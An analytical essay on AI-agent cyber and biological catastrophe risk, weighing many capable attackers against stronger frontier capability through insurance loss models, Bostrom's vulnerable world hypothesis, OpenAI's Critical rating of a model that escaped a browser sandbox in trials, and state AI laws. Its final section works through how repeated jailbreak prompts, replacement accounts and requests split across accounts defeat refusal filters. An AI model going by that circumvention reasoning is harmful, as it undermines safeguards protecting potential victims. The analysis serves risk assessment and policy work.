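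Financial loss is a bad measure of the harm from espionage, since stolen secrets can matter a great deal without appearing in anyone's accounts. The SolarWinds intruders also wanted to stay hidden and might have caused enormous disruption if they had tried, so the small financial loss is better evidence of their aims than of their abilities.

A large data theft doesn't necessarily disrupt services either. In February 2026, a single hacker used coding agents to breach nine Mexican government agencies, potentially exposing data on up to 195 million people, slightly more than the Change Healthcare attack affected. Currat and colleagues list no outage or financial loss from the Mexican breaches.

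These cases weaken the idea that a catastrophe requires a sophisticated attacker. They do not show that skill is unimportant, because a list of disasters leaves out all the attacks that caused none. Suppose three of 100,000 ordinary attacks and one of 1,000 advanced attacks end in disaster. Ordinary attacks then cause three quarters of the disasters, even though each advanced attack is about 33 times as likely to cause one.

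With these invented rates, doubling the number of ordinary attacks would add three disasters, while doubling the number of advanced ones would add only one. But if agents turned a tenth of the ordinary attacks into advanced ones, the expected number of disasters would rise from four to almost 14. Nobody knows the real rates, because estimating them would require counting the failed and minor attacks at each skill level, most of which go unrecorded.

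### Why the average says little about the worst case

Cyber losses are heavy-tailed, meaning a few events make up much of the total. Suppose attackers hit 1,000 firms in a year, and 989 lose $100,000 each, ten lose $10 million each and one loses $1 billion. The total is about $1.2 billion, and one firm accounts for 83% of it. The average loss is $1.2 million, which is 12 times the typical loss but less than 0.01% of a $15 billion loss, if one that large were possible. Without the $1 billion loss, the average would be about $200,000.

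Researchers often describe such losses with a Pareto distribution. If *m* is the smallest loss considered, the chance that a loss exceeds some larger amount *x* is:

**P(loss > x) = (m / x)^α**

The tail index α measures how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger, so a lower α means a heavier tail. If α is 1 or less, the theoretical average loss is infinite. Real losses are limited by the world's total wealth, but in practice the average of past losses keeps jumping as new disasters occur, so it isn't reliable.

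Published estimates of α fall on both sides of 1, the value below which the average loss is infinite. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites studies that put α for cyber losses between 0.6 and 0.7. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) examined losses from 2008 to 2020 and found them mostly of the infinite-mean type, whatever the business sector. But *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022), which used complaints to the French gendarmerie, estimated α at 1.24. On that estimate, the average is finite and insurers can calculate a premium, although the variance is still infinite.

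The difference may look small, but it matters enormously for the largest losses. Out of 10,000 losses of at least $100,000, the formula gives these expected numbers:

| Losses above | α = 0.65 | α = 1.24 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 2,239 | 575 |
| $10 million | 501 | 33 |
| $100 million | 112 | 2 |
| $1 billion | 25 | 0.1 |

The two estimates differ by a factor of about four at $1 million and about 230 at $1 billion. Part of the difference may come from the data. If a database is more likely to include large losses than small ones, the tail will look heavier than it is.

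Under either estimate, the next record loss could be much larger than the worst so far. If an attack breaks the record, the chance that it costs more than ten times the old record is 22% with α at 0.65 and 6% with α at 1.24. For a record of $10 billion, like NotPetya's, that would mean a loss above $100 billion. These figures are only illustrative, because the published estimates mostly describe individual incidents, and worldwide events may follow a different pattern.

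### How insurers model the risk

Insurers usually estimate the number of claims (frequency) and the cost of each claim (severity) separately, and the two can move in different directions. Allianz Commercial's *Cyber security resilience 2025* reports that the number of claims in the first half of 2025 was in line with a year earlier, while severity fell by more than 50%. Allianz attributes the improvement to larger companies' spending on security. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* reports stable frequency in several markets in 2025 but a record average cost of $10.2 million for an American data breach. Both sets of figures predate the large gains in agents' abilities during 2026.

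Multiplying frequency by severity gives an expected loss but tends to underestimate how much claims depend on one another. Accumulation risk is insurers' term for the danger that one cause will hit many clients at once. Currat and colleagues consider it the industry's main problem, ahead of ordinary ransomware.

To estimate accumulation, the risk that one event causes losses for many clients at once, insurers simulate many possible events, such as a failure at a cloud provider or a worm in common software, and work out which clients each would hit. This requires knowing each client's suppliers and those suppliers' own suppliers, and insurers often lack that information. Three companies provide most of the models, and their results for the same set of clients can differ. Some analysts instead start from a real event and change one detail, so they might ask what WannaCry would have done without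 the kill switch.

Insurers have mostly stressed AI's effect on the frequency of losses. In *Generative AI* (2024), Lloyd's, the London insurance market, predicted that smaller losses would become more frequent, severe and varied for 12 to 24 months, then level off as defences caught up. It expected only a moderate increase in what it called manageable catastrophes. These usually happen when attackers lose control of campaigns they wanted to keep contained, and AI might help them keep control. Lloyd's treated destructive attacks by states separately and was unsure how much AI would increase that risk.

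Lloyd's thought a sharp rise in catastrophes was very unlikely without "massive improvements in AI effectiveness", and it considered such improvements improbable. An agent that can take over AISI's hardened test network for $168 looks like one. Lloyd's argument about containment is also weaker if Murphy and Stone are right that restraint is harder to coordinate when there are more attackers.

In March 2026, Munich Re's *Cyber insurance* (2026) said the company's experts expected agents to affect the frequency of attacks more than their severity in the near term. A month later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos. CyberCube, which builds catastrophe models for insurers, responded by reviewing how badly a single year could go. Its *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026) gives a 25% chance that the loss ratio (claims as a percentage of premiums) will be at least 10 percentage points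 above plan, a 10% chance of at least 20 points, and a chance in the low single digits of at least 30 points. American insurers' loss ratios rose by an average of 30 points in 2019, after ransomware became available as a service. One such year is compatible with the model, since an event with a 3% chance each year has a 26% chance of happening at least once in ten years.

CyberCube's catastrophe model also has a "High" frequency setting for periods when attacks become easier or attackers care less about being noticed. The Casualty Actuarial Society suggests that actuaries reconsider the frequency assumptions in catastrophe models. Both treat the number of attacks as a cause of catastrophes as well as ordinary losses, which matters when comparing volume with sophistication. If more people attack, someone is more likely to hit a supplier that many companies use. Ford's *AI turns cyber from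 a frequency story into an accumulation one* (September 2026) goes further and makes accumulation the main concern.

Despite the warnings, cyber insurance prices were still falling in October, according to *Dimon says AI cyber risk is up tenfold* (Sellers, 2026). Falling prices are only weak evidence that the danger is small. Competition pushes prices down, policies cap payouts and often exclude attacks by states, and cyber insurance covers only about 1% of the world's cyber losses. An insurer can therefore set a sensible price for its own share of a disaster that would be ruinous for everyone else. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes catastrophes caused by the most advanced agents as almost uninsurable in private markets, because the losses would be too large and too closely linked.

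### Beyond the historical record

No cyberattack is known to have caused mass death. If the yearly chance had been constant, 30 years without such an attack would not rule out a chance of almost 10% a year. The chance has surely varied, because attackers' tools and society's dependence on computers have both changed.

Modest skill has been enough to cause billions of dollars of losses, but there is no comparable evidence on whether it would be enough to kill thousands of people. The four costliest attacks did most of their measured damage by stopping work and forcing companies to rebuild their systems. Killing many people would probably require physical effects, or a long failure of services that keep people alive. Cyberattacks can cause physical damage, as in one that Currat and colleagues describe on a German steel mill, which began with deceptive emails and ended with the uncontrolled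 shutdown of a blast furnace. But those intruders had to get control of the plant's operating systems, which none of the four costliest attacks required.

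## Whether many capable attackers or a few stronger ones pose the greater catastrophic risk

Agents could make a cyber catastrophe more likely by improving the best attackers or by adding many competent ones. Which matters more depends on why cyberattacks have not already done far more damage. Perhaps the most dangerous targets have been too hard to break into. Perhaps many people could have broken into them, but almost none wanted a disaster. Or perhaps attacks have rarely coincided on a scale that overwhelms responders. Biological attacks need separate treatment because a single success could do much more harm.

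### Well-defended targets

On one view, only attackers near the capability ceiling can cause a catastrophe, so the catastrophic risk depends on how high that ceiling gets. Some computer systems, such as those that keep a national power grid in balance, could do enormous harm in the wrong hands. If their operators defend them well, a moderately skilled attacker has almost no chance of taking them over, and a thousand such attackers don't have much more. The thousand will do damage elsewhere, but if each of them costs a different company $1 million, the economy can absorb the $1 billion in losses.

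Lohn's model of attackers who learn from their failures supports this view for networks with many layers of defence. In his example of 100,000 attackers facing 15 layers, changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Chance that at least one attacker gets through undetected |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| Twice as many attackers | 9% |
| Attackers beat each layer on one try in ten instead of one in 20 | Almost 100% |
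| Twice as many layers | Less than one in 10 million |

Doubling how often attackers beat a layer adds as many expected break-ins as multiplying the number of attackers by about 2,200. Against a network like this, a moderate gain in skill can therefore matter more than a huge increase in the number of attacks.

Many critical systems are nothing like this network. According to RUSI, Horne said in June 2026 that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its supporting organisations in the year to May. He complained that missing basic protections made far too many significant incidents possible. Murphy and Stone cite another paper by Lohn, which notes that small organisations, often including infrastructure providers, are short of money for cyber defence.

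Organizations can leave known weaknesses unfixed for years. *National Cyber Security Centre warns of AI-powered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (O'Sullivan, 2026) describes the ransomware attack that crippled the council of Scotland's Western Isles in November 2023. Auditors found that the council had known about many of the exploited vulnerabilities since 2021–22 but had never fixed them.

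Against such targets, having more attackers greatly raises the chance that one succeeds. If the network in Lohn's example had only two layers, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of 20 attackers got through undetected.

An attacker who gets into a critical system is still far from causing a catastrophe. Taking over one small town's water supply can do serious harm there, but not across a country. Weak defences matter on a national scale only if a great deal depends on one weak system, as with Change Healthcare, or if many weak systems fail together. The case for watching how capable the strongest attackers become therefore depends on how well operators know which systems are critical.

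The answer also depends on how long top capability stays scarce. When only people could carry out the hardest attacks, a state might keep its lead for years. Open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by months. A target that only the best agent can breach this year may be within reach of thousands of people next year, unless its owners improve its defences. The capability of the best agents then determines when a target first becomes vulnerable, and the number of attackers has more influence on whether anyone exploits it afterwards.

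### People who want mass harm

States have usually been the actors most capable of causing a catastrophe, but they have reason not to, because their victims may retaliate and the damage may spread to their own side. Iraq, for example, never used its biological weapons, probably because it was unsure they would work and feared retaliation, according to *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (Sandbrink, 2023). Someone who wants mass death and does not care about surviving is much harder to deter. Such people are very rare, so the danger they pose depends on how many people have the means to cause a catastrophe.

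The best-known version of this idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, civilisation is extremely likely to be devastated unless the world gets much better at preventing it. At present, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law, no institution can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom calls people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual".

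He asks what would have happened if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. No single person could easily destroy hundreds of cities, but hundreds of people would probably each destroy at least one, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity, without needing to coordinate.

Bostrom contrasts this with a weapon that only a few actors have. If only one in a million of those able to launch a nuclear first strike would choose to do so, it would not be very alarming that a handful were able to. The same rate becomes alarming when millions of people have an equally destructive weapon. The arithmetic is simple:

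**expected attempts = number of capable people × share who would try**

The table shows how much the number of capable people matters, using an invented example. In the example, one capable person in a million tries to cause a catastrophe each year, and 1% of attempts succeed.

| Capable people | Expected attempts | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
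| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1% |
| 10 million | 10 | More than 99.9% | About 10% |

Better tools for the original 1,000 people could at most raise their success rate from 1% to 100%. Their chance of causing a catastrophe would then be 0.1%, about a hundredth of the chance with 10 million capable people who mostly fail.

Bostrom considers it an open question whether his hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way. Bostrom counts an event as devastation only if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts global output by more than half for over a decade. No cyberattack has come close to that. His reasoning about rare motives can still apply to smaller catastrophes,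 and probably to more people, since more would be willing to cause them.

The multiplication assumes that people who want mass harm are as able to carry it out as anyone else with the same tools. They may be less able, because someone disturbed enough to want thousands of people dead may be too erratic to plan for months, raise money and avoid arrest. If only one in 100 of those who would try could persist that long, the ten expected attempts in the last row would fall to 0.1 serious ones.

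Experience also suggests that the share who would try is small. Many people have had the skill to do serious damage with computers, and very few seem to have attempted anything like mass murder with them. But even a record with no attempts would not rule out a rate high enough to matter. If a million people had been capable for a year and none had tried, the true rate could still be about three in a million per year, which is higher than the rate in the example.

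Past attackers may also be a poor guide to new ones. Becoming a skilled hacker used to take years of study, which probably screened out many impulsive or unstable people. Agents remove much of that screening, so a larger share of the people who gain the ability may misuse it. Sandbrink argues that if AI makes a feat of laboratory biology seem more achievable, more people may try it, and one of them may succeed. Bostrom expects a spectacular attack to give others the same idea.

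In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that the size of the apocalyptic residual depends on social conditions, and that totalitarian regimes and ideologies radicalise a significant part of it. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, which is not evidence of how common such people are. Still, if political conditions raised the share of such people from one to ten in a million, that would add as many attempts as a tenfold increase in capable people.

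Attackers can also cause a catastrophe without intending to. Bostrom notes that some hackers have shut down city services for money and that others seem to act out of ideology or curiosity. He thinks far fewer people would use nuclear weapons than would carry out a malicious hack. But hackers can still cause wide disruption by accident, as those who hit Colonial Pipeline said they had. If 10 million ordinary attackers each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of causing a disaster by mistake, the expected number of disasters would be ten a year. In cyberspace, recklessness may therefore be a better reason to worry about the number of attackers than the desire for mass death.

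The case is weakest in assuming that deterrence keeps states from being the main danger. The NCSC believes that state actors were behind about 75% of the infrastructure incidents it managed in the year to May 2026, so deterrence does not stop states from attacking infrastructure. It may stop them from causing mass casualties in peacetime, but a war could change that. Bostrom has a separate category for technologies that give powerful actors strong incentives to cause mass destruction, for instance because whoever strikes first has a large advantage. In those conditions the motive for mass destruction is no longer rare, and a few capable states are enough to cause a catastrophe.

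### Many attacks at once

Ordinary attacks can also become catastrophic when they combine, even if none of them is technically impressive. Chatham House's *The UK must prioritize cybersecurity or be left dangerously exposed* (October 2025) warned of a "cascading cyber crisis" in which coordinated or interconnected attacks spread rapidly.

In a recent, mild case, a suspected cyberattack on 2 November 2026 caused refrigeration problems at supermarkets in at least nine European countries, and some had to throw away food. eNCA's *Fridge cyberattack hits supermarkets across Europe* (2026) reports that the EU warned of a deliberate attempt to disrupt its food supply. CircleID's *Cyberattacks on Supermarket Refrigeration Systems Spread Across Europe* counts more than 100 affected stores and mentions vulnerabilities in internet-connected controllers. The failures became a matter for the EU because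 they hit shops from Sweden to Portugal on the same day, whereas a broken freezer in one shop is only a nuisance. Whether or not the attackers used AI, an agent that can find and operate thousands of exposed controllers could make such attacks easier.

Many attacks become one disaster only if they succeed together. An invented example shows how much this matters. Attackers make 10,000 attempts a year, each against a different organisation, and 10% succeed on average. One year in ten is a bad year, in which attackers can exploit a flaw in a widely used product. The third column gives the correlation between any two attempts, where 0 means that their successes are unrelated and 1 means that they always succeed or fail together.

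| Success rate in ordinary years | Success rate in the bad year | Correlation | Successes in the bad year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 1,000 |
| 9% | 19% | 0.01 | 1,900 |
| 5% | 55% | 0.25 | 5,500 |
| 0% | 100% | 1 | 10,000 |

A weak correlation makes the bad year roughly twice as bad as the others, and a correlation of 0.25 makes it 11 times as bad. The successful attacks also have to happen within a short period, before the victims can install a fix or recover. A year of steady break-ins through one flaw would do a lot of damage but would not overwhelm everyone at once.

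The other requirement is that simultaneous attacks do more harm than the same attacks spread out. They often would, because organisations share the people who help them recover. For example, ransomware might shut down 1,200 hospitals in a year in a country with 100 specialist recovery teams, each of which needs a month to restore one hospital. If 100 attacks came each month, each hospital would be down for one month, making 1,200 hospital-months of disruption in total. If all the attacks came in January, the first 100 hospitals would be down for one month, the next 100 for two, and the last 100 for the whole year. The total would be 7,800 hospital-months, more than six times as much, and patients would have no other hospitals to go to.

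Lohn's work helps distinguish correlation among repeated attempts on one target from correlation among attacks on different targets. If agents vary their methods enough to make their attempts independent, repetition works better against one strong target, but many different targets are less likely to fall at once. By contrast, a shared exploit can open thousands of networks on the same day but is useless against any network that lacks the flaw.

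One attacker could get around this trade-off by collecting access slowly and using it all at once. If agents have a 10% chance of breaking into each of 10,000 organisations, using whatever method works in each, the attacker will almost always end up with access to close to 1,000, even if the successes are independent. The attacker can then damage them all on the same day. Only the timing has to be coordinated, and one person with many agents can do that more easily than thousands of unconnected criminals.

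Keeping 1,000 footholds secret would be difficult. If defenders had only a 0.1% chance per day of finding any particular one, they would have a 63% chance per day of finding at least one. If the agents used the same malware everywhere, defenders could then search for it and remove most of the other footholds, but if the agents wrote different code for each victim, one discovery might reveal very little about the rest.

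In general, mass attacks are conspicuous, and defenders learn from the first wave. A researcher stopped WannaCry on its first evening. O'Sullivan reports that Edinburgh's council took its website offline in October 2026 after the discovery of two critical flaws in PHP, the software behind a large share of the world's websites. Taking a website offline is inconvenient, but it removes the target while technicians install a fix.

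The refrigeration attacks show that defenders can learn too slowly. Three weeks before the second wave, attackers had remotely taken control of refrigeration systems in hundreds of French supermarkets and independent stores, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Cyberattacks Target Supermarket Refrigeration Systems Across Europe* (2026). Zorz (2026), in *Second wave of refrigeration cyberattacks hits European supermarkets*, describes the later attacks as similar. France was not among the nine countries eNCA listed in November, so French shops may have learned from the first wave while shops elsewhere did not, or the attackers may simply have moved on. Nobody had claimed either wave, and investigators were still looking for links between them.

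Defenders also find it harder to learn when too many flaws come to light at once. In May 2026, the NCSC's Whitehouse warned of a "Patch Wave", a surge of security fixes as AI finds hidden flaws faster, according to ThaiCERT's *National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI is accelerating vulnerability discovery* (2026). If 50 urgent fixes arrive in a week and a company can test and install only ten, it ends the week with a backlog of 40, which may include the fix for the most important flaw.

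Speed is probably the deciding factor. If an attack spreads over several weeks, a warning from the first victims can protect most of the others, but if agents attack every target within an hour, the warning comes too late and it hardly matters how easily the attack is detected. An attacker who wants to destroy systems, unlike a spy, has to stay hidden only until the damage begins.

### Why biology may be different

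Sandbrink's 2023 paper makes a distinction much like the one between volume and sophistication. He argues that large language models mainly give more people access to existing biological capabilities, while biological design tools (AI systems trained on biological data to help design proteins or other biological agents) mainly increase the worst harm that a skilled group could cause.

Language models could widen access by explaining specialist knowledge to non-experts and helping them plan and work out why an experiment failed. Sandbrink's main historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult that tried to make biological weapons. Its lead scientist had a doctorate in virology but apparently misunderstood a basic point about one agent and could not get a laboratory procedure to work for another, despite having the relevant protocols. A language model might have helped with both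 problems. Sandbrink notes that the cult also failed for other reasons.

Some laboratory skill is "tacit knowledge", which people rarely write down or cannot easily put into words. Sandbrink expects AI to help with undocumented adjustments to a procedure and with combining knowledge from several fields. AI would help much less with physical skills such as handling a pipette, unless robots took over the work.

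Design tools pose a different problem because they might one day let someone create a pathogen worse than anything in nature. Natural pathogens may face a trade-off between how easily they spread and how deadly they are, according to a hypothesis Sandbrink cites, and design tools might let someone overcome it. The tools might also make biological weapons more predictable, and so more attractive to states that have avoided them. Both possibilities were speculative in 2023, and Sandbrink thought designing such a pathogen would still take considerable skill, time and resources.

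The most important difference between biological attacks and cyberattacks is how many must succeed to cause a catastrophe. A contagious pathogen multiplies after its release. If each infected person infects two others, about a million people are infected in the twentieth round alone. Computer worms also multiply, and much faster, but engineers can disconnect machines, restore them from backups and send the same fix to millions of them within hours. Deaths from a pathogen can't be reversed, and developing and distributing a vaccine takes far longer than distributing a software fix.

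Bostrom illustrates the difference with two imaginary weapons, each of which five semi-skilled people could build in a year. One is a small, bulky nuclear bomb. It would make terrorists much more dangerous, but most cities would probably survive. The other is a biological agent that could kill billions if released at a single point. Bostrom thinks this weapon would probably destroy civilisation within a few years, because only one group would have to succeed.

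In the rare-intent example, suppose ten attempts are expected and 10% succeed, so the expected number of successes is one. If one success is enough for a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 63%. If a catastrophe takes ten successes in the same period and the attempts are independent, the chance is about one in nine million. The number of attempts alone is therefore a much greater worry in biology, where one success can be enough, than in cyberspace, where a catastrophe usually also requires a shared flaw, coordination or an unusually important target.

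Access to a laboratory is also a barrier to making a biological weapon, Murphy and Stone point out, while anyone can launch a cyberattack from a laptop. An agent that makes 10 million people capable of a serious cyberattack might make only a few thousand capable of a serious biological one. Some pathogens, such as the anthrax that Aum Shinrikyo tried to use, do not normally pass from person to person, so the harm depends largely on how much the attacker can make and disperse. The claim that one success may be enough therefore applies only to pathogens that can cause a pandemic.

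Agents weaken Sandbrink's distinction, as he expected. He predicted that language models would become "autonomous science agents" that divide a project into tasks, operate specialised design tools and direct laboratory robots. Such an agent would both widen access and raise the ceiling. It could also replace part of a team. Sandbrink notes that the Soviet and Iraqi weapons programmes struggled to coordinate large groups in secret, and a small group with capable agents would have less of this problem.

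The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) includes agents and AI-enabled autonomous laboratories among the advances that can speed up discovery and change how experiments work. It cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. The count is evidence that the tools are spreading, but it doesn't measure how many people could use them to cause harm. Most were presumably built for ordinary research, and anything designed with them still has to work outside the computer.

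### When each argument wins

Peak capability matters most while few actors have the best agents and the systems where a single breach could cause a catastrophe are well defended. It also matters most when a state has a strong reason to attack, as in a war, because more attackers are then not needed to produce one with a motive.

The number of capable people matters most once ordinary users can get tools good enough for a catastrophic attack and the remaining steps take little money, patience or physical equipment, especially where one success is enough. The number can also matter where nobody wants a disaster, if ordinary attacks carry even a tiny chance of causing one by accident.

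Simultaneous attacks pose a greater catastrophic risk than a few stronger ones when many organisations share a flaw or supplier, attackers can reach them faster than defenders can pass on a warning, and the victims compete for the same help. If any of these conditions is missing, a large number of attacks is more likely to cause heavy insurance losses than a catastrophe.

A last invented example compares states with individuals. Ten states each have a 0.1% chance per year of attempting a catastrophic attack, and half of such attempts would succeed, so states cause 0.005 expected catastrophes a year. There are also ten million capable individuals, and one in a million of them tries each year, which makes ten attempts. The individuals are the greater danger if more than one in 2,000 of their attempts succeeds.

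The comparison depends most on that success rate, which existing tests do not measure. Zero Energy, for instance, ends when a model takes control of a company's research systems. An attacker who wanted a catastrophe would still have to use control of a network to cause mass harm, and nobody knows how often an amateur with an agent could do that.

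## How safeguards and legal thresholds treat scale and peak capability

AI companies and legislators have had to decide which capabilities need special safeguards and which harms count as catastrophic without knowing whether more attacks or more sophisticated attacks are the greater danger. OpenAI has a threshold for each danger. Laws in California and New York count only harm from a single incident, so they mostly leave out a rise in ordinary attacks, however large.

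### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is its policy for managing severe risks from its models. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could create unprecedented ones.

For cyberattacks, a model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up operations. It might do so by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches Critical if it can do either of these things:

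- find zero-days and build working exploits for them, at every level of severity, in many hardened critical systems without human help
- devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with AI laws, has matching tiers. Its examples for the lower tier include automating existing attacks and increasing their volume.

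High and Critical don't divide neatly into volume and difficulty. A model that can only attack neglected networks might not reach High, even though it could greatly increase the number of attacks. Critical also depends on more than difficulty, because its first condition requires a model to succeed in many systems without a person's help. Spy agencies and surveillance vendors already exploit zero-days in well-protected products, so a model could meet that condition by doing only what people have already done. Its users would no longer need a team of rare experts, so many more people could work near the capability ceiling.

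Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) is structured differently, around a roadmap for safety work and a series of risk reports, with provisions for external review. The companies' practices are more alike. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Anthropic and Google also restrict the most cyber-capable configurations of their recent models to separate access tiers.

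### How OpenAI came to rate Astra Critical

In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' best score on a capture-the-flag exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. OpenAI first treated a released model as High in February 2026.

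Six months later, on 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which was still in development. It paused internal work on the model wherever that work did not meet new security requirements. On 1 September it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and two days later it released the model with restrictions.

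The strongest evidence came from two long trials described in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Astra had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system, with up to 64 subagents working on parts of the problem. Human experts supervised the trials for safety and checked the results but could not suggest ideas.

After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then found that the test version lacked some of the official release's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that release. In the other trial, it took less than 12 hours to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of the operating system. The browser result goes further than the one in Irregular's tests, where the sandbox was switched off.

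The benchmark results are less convincing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which uses 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but its training data may have included information about some of them. In one case it failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different one and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test.

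Whether this adds up to "many" hardened systems is a matter of judgement. OpenAI has described full success against one browser and one operating system, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. But a failed test doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability, and OpenAI treats its results as a lower bound. AISI's later result on Zero Energy also supports the rating, because the test involved an attack on a whole network from a general goal, as in the second condition.

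### What counts as a catastrophe in law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute materially to one of two outcomes. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. The harm must arise from "a single incident" in which a model does one of the following:

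- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

The final version of New York's RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, has almost the same definition. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). But the version that New York's legislature first passed, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), did not require the harm to come from a single incident. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also covered a series of cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as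 well as a single one, according to ASIS International's *California’s Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*.

| Text | Harm to people | Financial harm | Must it come from one incident? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Mass casualties | At least $500 million | No |
| RAISE Act as first passed (2025) | At least 100 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | No |
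| SB 53 (2025) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes |
| RAISE Act, final version (2026) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes |

Suppose agents carry out 10,000 unrelated extortion attacks in a year, each costing the victim $500,000. The total is $5 billion, but no single attack comes close to the threshold. One attack that destroys $1.1 billion of property would exceed it. Under the first version of the RAISE Act, the 10,000 attacks could have counted together if they met its other conditions.

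There is a good argument for the single-incident condition. Hundreds of millions of people use the leading models, and some use them for fraud. Over several years, a popular model might contribute to $1 billion of ordinary crime without being unusually dangerous, and other laws already cover that crime. The condition reserves the special duties in these laws for rare disasters. Those duties are mostly to publish safety plans, assess risks and report serious incidents. But the condition also means that a developer could meet them without ever estimating how much its model adds to ordinary cybercrime.

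Linked attacks are harder to classify, because neither law defines "incident". NotPetya looks like one incident, since a single worm did the damage. A campaign like the one against ConnectWise and its customers is harder to count. If hundreds of unconnected criminals exploited the same flaw in the same week, a court might count hundreds of incidents, even though hospitals would be as overwhelmed as if one group had carried out every attack. Both laws are therefore least clear about the kind of catastrophe that more attacks would be most likely to cause.

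Other parts of the definition could also exclude serious attacks. The operators of GTG-1002 approved the main steps of their campaign, which might count as meaningful human supervision. If so, a billion-dollar attack run the same way could fall outside the cyberattack category, whereas for biological weapons, expert advice from a model is enough. Much of the cost of past cyber disasters was lost business, and whether that counts as "damage to, or loss of, property" is debatable. New York's final version explicitly excludes falls in share value.

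Both laws also apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Some of the cheap models that attackers use with Artex may be below that threshold. The California Legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models behind the frontier might pose catastrophic risks in the future, which might require further laws.

OpenAI's governance framework also uses the single-incident test. The three catastrophes it plans for with Astra are all single incidents: a self-spreading exploit for a widely used system, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. They don't include a general rise in ransomware, yet the company's lower tier is about scaling up attacks. The two positions are consistent if more attacks make one very large incident more likely, as some insurers' models assume.

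### How imperfect filters affect each kind of attack

A filter that blocks most harmful requests can greatly reduce the number of people who get help, but it does much less to stop one determined attacker. OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) can illustrate this. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% of the time, and Astra refused 91.5% of the time.

If 1,000 people each tried one such prompt and gave up after a refusal, about 410 would get help from Sol and 85 from Astra, or 79% fewer. If one group instead tried 34 different prompts, and the attempts were independent, it would be almost certain to succeed at least once with Sol and would have a 95% chance with Astra.

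Real attackers would do worse than this, because OpenAI chose prompts that were hard to resist and tested the models without the other filters it uses in its products. A second filter that independently caught 95% of what Astra let through would raise the number of attempts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success from 34 to about 700. The second filter helps much less if the same prompts get past both. OpenAI therefore trains its model to refuse dangerous biological requests separately from the classifiers that check for them.

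Each of an attacker's 700 attempts also gives the company a chance to notice. If each refusal carried a 1% chance of a permanent ban, the attacker's chance of getting past both filters would fall to about 30%. But if the attacker could replace each banned account, nine accounts would bring the chance back up to 96%. Bans therefore stop persistent attackers only if new accounts are hard to get.

OpenAI tests the model against a persistent automated attacker that adapts to its answers. The model passes only if it gives no harmful help in any of a set number of attempts. Persistence can also count against a user, since OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company can make Astra refuse a wider range of requests from users it has flagged as potentially high-risk. This should work best against someone who keeps using the same account. It works less well against an attacker who splits the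 work into harmless-looking requests and spreads them over several accounts, a tactic OpenAI lists among the threats it considers.

The damage from one successful misuse of a model depends on what the attacker gets. A criminal who uses a company's model to run extortion attacks needs it again for every victim, so each ban interrupts the attacks. But a group that obtains a working exploit for a popular product can copy it and no longer needs the model.

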